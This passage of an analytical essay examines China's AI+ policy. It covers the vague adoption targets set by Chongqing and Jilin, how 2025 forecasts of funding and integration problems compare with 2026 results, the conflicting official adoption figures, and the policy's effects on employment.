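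In July 2026 the Chongqing government issued a longer plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), with a table of 13 indicators, most of which have a 2025 figure and a 2030 target. The number of AI companies is to rise from 392 to 1,000, and the number of high-quality datasets from 85 to 5,000. The penetration rate of terminals, agents and similar applications has a 2030 target of 90 percent, but the table shows only a dash for 2025. The table also doesn't define the rate, and it has no columns for 2026 or 2027, the target years in the city's earlier promises.

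So Chongqing promised to pass 70 percent within about a year without publishing its starting rate. Officials probably left it out because they had no agreed method for measuring it, not out of carelessness, since they could count companies, datasets and computing power. The July plan supports this explanation, as it says the city will build a system for monitoring key AI indicators "in accordance with national arrangements". If the NDRC had defined the rate at its press conference ten months earlier, the plan shows no sign of that definition.

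The table also labels the penetration rate "expected". In Chinese planning, an expected indicator is roughly a forecast that the government hopes will be met, mainly through the market, while a binding one is an obligation. Only two of the 13 indicators are binding, and both concern content safety. Illegal information may make up no more than 5 percent of training data, and at least 90 percent of what models generate must pass inspection. These two have no 2025 figures either.

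Other places have been less ambitious. Jilin province, in the north-east, repeated the national wording and the goal of more than 90 percent by 2030, according to 第一财经's *吉林：到2030年新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90％* (2026). Nobody has defined the rate, so a city can promise a higher one at very little risk, and an early date shows enthusiasm to superiors in Beijing. Chongqing may also expect to adopt AI faster than Jilin.

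### Signals and accountability

Like Hope, Sheehan sees central technology policies as signals, and adds that officials expect rewards for responding in almost any way. After the 2017 national AI plan, a Beijing district police bureau spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Neither needed a precise national target to act. Sheehan concludes that such targets matter because of the reactions they provoke, and calls the penetration rates "more gestural than actual".

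The USSC argues that even without a measure, the 2027 deadline pushes institutions to start projects immediately. Chongqing's action plan, which came less than four months after the Opinions, is good evidence for this. A loose target can also be useful while the technology is changing. If the State Council had fixed a definition of an AI phone in 2025, manufacturers might have designed products to satisfy it, and the definition could have been out of date well before 2030.

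Sheehan also calls the targets wildly optimistic and "borderline impossible" to hit. This is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can measure them, unless Sheehan has a demanding definition in mind. Reaching 70 percent of people by 2027 could be easy if owning one AI-equipped device is enough, but it looks hopeless if most machines and workflows must run on AI.

The case against vague targets is that no one can be held to account for missing them. An official who has spent public money on AI can point to the effort, and superiors have no agreed figure for judging the result. This is a particular problem for the NDRC, which cannot give other ministries orders but could have used a common measure to show which of them were falling behind. The measure would also have supported the NDRC's warning against duplication, because a province that could see adoption levelling off would have grounds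 to stop subsidising more of the same.

The signalling argument is persuasive for the first year or two, when the main aim is to get officials moving, but it is a much weaker defence of the percentages themselves. The State Council could have sent the same signal with a deadline and a list of priorities, as it did for 2035. By publishing a figure for 2027, it created an expectation that someone would report against it. The NDRC's late-2026 figure of more than 80 percent, in Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), is for AI in "key industries", a different measure from the one in the Opinions. If officials choose which group to measure after seeing the data, they can pick one that meets the target.

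## Carrying out the policy: forecasts of 2025 and results to December 2026

Sheehan thinks AI+ works mainly by prompting other people to act, which would make vague targets matter less. He describes such policies as "call-and-response". The leadership calls by publishing grand goals and a long list of things to promote. Officials respond with whatever their positions allow, because they expect better performance ratings and faster promotion. For example, a university president opens an AI research centre, or a transport official signs up a self-driving project. Companies and private investors then quickly join in, hoping for subsidies and large profits.

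Many of these projects are wasteful, but together they bring money and people into the field. If the technology has enough uses, the successes spread and can make up for the failures. Sheehan followed Internet+ and the 2017 AI plan closely and believes both had a real effect, though he concedes that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from growth already under way.

The method requires plenty of spare money and investors who believe that following the government's lead will be profitable. In September 2025, Sheehan and Singer both argued that China no longer had either.

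### Why two specialists expected it to fall short

Local governments used to raise a great deal of money by selling land, and the housing slump cut that income. According to figures Sheehan cites from the research firm Rhodium Group, fiscal revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Some local governments had stopped paying staff and contractors, or were pressing businesses for new fines and supposed back taxes. Hospitals and universities were also short of cash, and AI+ relies on such institutions to buy and test AI.

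Private investment in Chinese AI companies had also shrunk. Sheehan gives these figures from the data provider ITJuzi. Dividing one column by the other gives the averages.

| Period | Deals | Total invested | Average deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 974 | $25 billion | $26 million |
| 2024 | 510 | $8.6 billion | $17 million |
| 2025, to early September | 507 | $5.7 billion | $11 million |

The number of deals was recovering, but the deals were getting smaller. AI companies in the rest of the world raised around $100 billion in the same part of 2025.

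Singer reports that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half year on year in early 2025, and that the second quarter's $4.7 billion was the lowest in a decade. ITJuzi counted only $5.7 billion over more than eight months, so the two sources probably count different things. Both show funding far below its peak, but Singer reports that it was still falling, while ITJuzi's total was on course to match 2024.

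Both writers also thought AI was harder to install than the technology of the Internet+ years. A restaurant could join a payment or delivery app quickly and benefit at once. In Singer's example, a hospital needs months or years to fit an AI system to its medical routines, its existing software and the regulations. Sheehan adds that a company needs either its own strong technical staff or a specialised start-up to do this work, and the start-ups were short of funding. The government can most easily mobilise state-owned enterprises, but they are not known for technical talent. When they and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek in early 2025, the newsletter ChinAI judged the results "shallow, narrow, and slow".

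Singer concluded that most AI+ projects would stall without investors willing to wait. Sheehan tended to agree, but hedged more. He thought China might well spread AI through its economy within five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States, but that an economic recovery, cheaper technology or determined entrepreneurs would then deserve the credit rather than AI+. His forecast is hard to refute because even rapid adoption would be consistent with it.

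### The replies

Sheehan also set out the opposing case. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Shenzhen had more money than most places and many of the start-ups, hardware makers and factories that AI+ needed. If they proved that AI was profitable, private companies could spread it to the rest of the country. Investors had held back through the crackdown on technology companies and the Covid lockdowns, so a clear signal from the State Council might bring them back, especially as a rising stock market gave them a way to sell their stakes. Integration is difficult everywhere, but Chinese engineers often work close to the factories where they can test and fix robots.

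He also argued that the policy gives officials permission to attempt AI projects. An official whose project fails can cite the State Council's document and is a little less likely to be punished. The policy may also influence judges. Chinese courts had yet to settle whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works, and the 2025 Opinions call for copyright rules suited to AI development. Permission costs the government almost nothing, so the shortage of cash affects this reply least. Permission helps more with legal and bureaucratic obstacles than with pilot projects, which still need a budget.

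### The call repeated

The leadership gave AI+ a more prominent place in its plans after 2025. The 15th Five-Year Plan, China's national plan for 2026 to 2030, includes a promise to "deepen and expand" AI+, according to People's Daily's *人工智能赋能千行百业* (2026). The State Council had issued the 2025 Opinions on its own. In October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee joined it in issuing opinions on new quality productive forces, which call for full implementation of AI+, Xinhua reported.

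At an NDRC briefing on 22 May, spokeswoman Li Chao said the commission was planning supporting documents, encouraging organisations to open up high-value uses of AI, and guiding developers to adapt Chinese models to Chinese chips, according to Xu (2026), in *NDRC*. At another briefing on 31 July, spokesman Jiang Yi reported that the country's computing capacity for AI was 2.8 times its level a year earlier, and promised faster work on an AI law. 张 and 刘 (2026), in *超30%增速 人工智能成为经济增长的澎湃动力源*, also quote him as saying that AI-related industries were still growing by more than 30 percent.

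Wang Ruomeng, deputy director of the NDRC's department of innovation and high-tech development, gave the fullest account on 3 November. In the Chinese text published by Yicai, Wang divides the work into three levels. For single uses of AI, the NDRC will organise projects on hard problems, starting with mining, work at height and disaster rescue. For whole industries, it will keep building the national pilot bases where companies test AI. For the country as a whole, it will write more detailed plans for key industries. Much of this repeats what the NDRC promised in August 2025, but some of the pilot bases now existed.

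By December there were more than 30 bases, according to Xinhua. One, in the eastern city of Jinan, covers industrial software, the programs manufacturers use for design, production control and management. The platform operator Inspur Yunzhou is building it and plans 20 demonstration uses that other companies can copy. The Jinan base is still under construction, so the total includes unfinished bases. It also doesn't count the companies that have tested anything or gone on to buy it, which would be a better measure of whether the bases lower costs.

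By October 2026 MIIT, the industry ministry, had held nearly 30 events to match suppliers with users, bringing together more than 5,000 companies. It had also just published a catalogue of over 1,000 valuable industrial uses of AI in 20 fields. The state broadcaster's report on the catalogue, *覆盖1000余个场景 工信部发布人工智能“产业导航图”* (朱 and 孙, 2026), also mentions experts' complaints that some companies were following blindly, that projects duplicated one another and that successes were hard to transfer. The NDRC had warned against the first two problems in August 2025. The third is more serious for the call-and-response method, because its successes must spread to make up for its failures.

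China was setting up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 38 countries had joined as founding members by November, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). This is the clearest progress in global cooperation, the sixth area of AI+. Wang said China would use open-source AI to make the technology a global public good.

### What does 80 percent count?

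On 20 July, the state radio network CNR (2026) reported the NDRC's figure of more than 80 percent for AI in key industries and traced it to data the NDRC released before that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua repeated the figure on 1 December. It had not changed in more than four months, which suggests that officials were quoting a single estimate rather than tracking a rate.

None of these reports identifies the "key" industries or explains what the figure of more than 80 percent measures, which could be a share of companies, factories, output or lines of business. People's Daily gives the figure next to a statement that 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicines, have developed more than 1,000 uses of AI, but does not connect the two.

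Other official figures for 2026 are much lower. In September a state research centre on industrial information security put the adoption rate of AI in key manufacturing uses at 34.2 percent for the first half of the year (马 and 汪, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, 2026). The centre also found that 10.6 percent of larger manufacturers, those above an official size threshold, were using large AI models to change their business. MIIT put the share of larger manufacturers using any AI technology at over 30 percent (Yicai, *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%*, 2026). In October the National Bureau of Statistics reported an adoption rate of more than one third for key uses at larger manufacturers (Yicai, *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3*, 2026).

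| Rate reported in 2026 | What it covers | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80 percent | AI in "key industries", unit not given | NDRC |
| Over 50 percent | People who use generative AI | People's Daily |
| 34.2 percent | AI in key manufacturing uses | State research centre |
| Over 30 percent | Larger manufacturers using any AI | MIIT |
| 10.6 percent | Larger manufacturers using large models | State research centre |

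These bodies all belong to the state, so their figures are independent of the NDRC but not of the government.

The 80 percent and 30 percent figures can both be true, but only under narrow conditions if both count companies. Suppose that the key industries are all in manufacturing and contain a share *s* of the larger manufacturers. If 80 percent of those companies use AI, they cannot make up more than the 30 percent or so of all larger manufacturers that use it:

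0.80 × *s* ≤ 0.30, so *s* ≤ 0.375

In that case, the key industries could contain at most about three eighths of larger manufacturers, and could reach that share only if no manufacturer outside them used AI. The NDRC more likely counts something broader than companies, or includes services such as finance and telecoms.

On any of these readings, 80 percent does not meet the State Council's 2027 target, which is for terminals, agents and similar applications, not AI of any kind in selected industries. A steelworks that installed camera inspection years ago could count towards the NDRC's figure without owning a new device or running an agent. English reports use "penetration rate" for both measures, which obscures the difference. In Chinese, the target is expressed as a 普及率, which suggests how common something has become among its possible users, while the NDRC's figure is a 渗透率, literally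 a "permeation rate".

The figure for people is closer to the target. People's Daily reports more than 700 million users of generative AI by mid-2026, over half the population. If officials count anyone who uses a chatbot, reaching 70 percent takes about 980 million people, or 280 million more, which looks achievable. If they count new devices, they are much further away. An Economic Daily article carried by Xinhua puts shipments of smart terminals of all kinds at over 100 million in the first half of 2026, enough for about one person in 14 if each buyer bought only one.

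### The forecasts against the results of 2026

The manufacturing figures mostly support the argument about integration. The rate for key uses was 5.5 points higher than the year before. If manufacturers went on gaining 5.5 points a year, they would need

(70 − 34.2) ÷ 5.5 ≈ 6.5 years

to reach 70 percent, which means around the end of 2032. Adoption of a new technology often speeds up, so this is an illustration of the distance and not a prediction. The gap between 30 percent using any AI and 10.6 percent using large models also suggests that much of the AI in factories is of older and simpler kinds.

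Chinese specialists gave reasons much like Singer's. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that the main obstacles in manufacturing were strict demands for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, more than any weakness in the models. Xinhua's *AI应用加速渗透三大产业 场景与规模优势显现* (2026) adds that machines and software in many factories cannot exchange data, which keeps AI in pilot projects. Neither problem is unique to China. The article cites a McKinsey finding that only about 20 percent of industrial companies worldwide use AI at scale in their core business.

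Some companies have also had successes that the forecasts gave little reason to expect. The Zhenhai refinery, which belongs to Sinopec, a state-owned company of the kind Sheehan doubted, uses AI in more than 70 percent of its business operations. Xinhua reported that a mould maker in Qingdao cut a week from the development of new orders with an AI programming agent and saves over 3 million yuan a year. But state media choose such cases because they went well, and Zhenhai is one of only 15 factories in the government's top grade.

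The pessimistic forecasts about money look less secure. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *九年之约，上海“日新日异”迈向“AI之城* (2026) describes a wave of listings from late 2025, including five by Shanghai companies within about a month. Three of the companies (MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX) design AI chips, Insilico develops drugs with AI and MiniMax builds large models. The listings bear out Sheehan's suggestion that investors would find it easier to sell their stakes, and that rich cities would lead. They are weaker evidence that venture capital has recovered, because the investors who profit from a listing put their money in years earlier. The five companies also do not mainly work on the slow task of fitting AI into hospitals and older factories, where Singer expected the shortage of money to hurt.

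The state can fill part of the gap. 朱 and 孙 mention a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion), slightly more than all the private investment that ITJuzi recorded for 2024. But a fund spends its money over several years, and this one doesn't solve the separate problem of local governments' budgets.

Other investment went largely into producing AI and its hardware. In the first ten months of 2026, investment rose by 59.6 percent in electronic circuit manufacturing, 13.8 percent in integrated circuits and 20.5 percent in information services, according to People's Daily. Yang expects AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure. Growth of this kind comes from adding capital, and new quality productive forces are supposed to make it less important.

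It is harder to judge whether the policy caused any of this. China's core AI industry grew by about 40 percent in 2025, but most of that year had passed before the State Council published the Opinions. Officials expect related industries to grow by more than 30 percent in 2026. These figures do not show that growth sped up after the Opinions were published. Sheehan thinks such policies have most of their effect in the first two years or so, which in this case run to August 2027. So far, Singer's claim about integration has held up better than the claim about money. His prediction that most projects would stall remains untested because nobody has published a count of stalled projects.

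### Jobs

The Opinions' sentence on employment risk also calls for officials to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. Sheehan considers the sentence very significant, because Chinese policy scholars had until recently ranked unemployment low among AI's risks. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan then drew national attention by protesting against Baidu's driverless taxis. Sheehan also passed on a rumour that the NDRC had commissioned a major study of the problem, but the NDRC did not confirm this at its 2026 briefings.

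On 7 July Wang said publicly that the NDRC would pay attention to AI's effect on employment, encourage AI that creates or improves jobs, and give priority to using AI for dangerous, dirty, tiring and repetitive work, according to National Business Daily (2026). The November choice of mining, work at height and disaster rescue fits this priority. These are sensible areas to start with because employers struggle to fill some of these jobs and automation can save lives.

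The rule protects workers less than it seems to, because many jobs are repetitive. At the Daqing oilfield, AI systems have replaced 82.3 percent of manual inspections. Xinhua describes this as improving the structure of the workforce and does not mention what happened to the inspectors. The rule also sets only an order of priority, so companies can automate safer work at the same time. Xinhua reported that the software company Kingdee now sells more than 15 finance agents that handle accounts from vouchers to analysis. Many graduates seek such office work, and youth unemployment was already above 17 percent when Singer wrote in September 2025.
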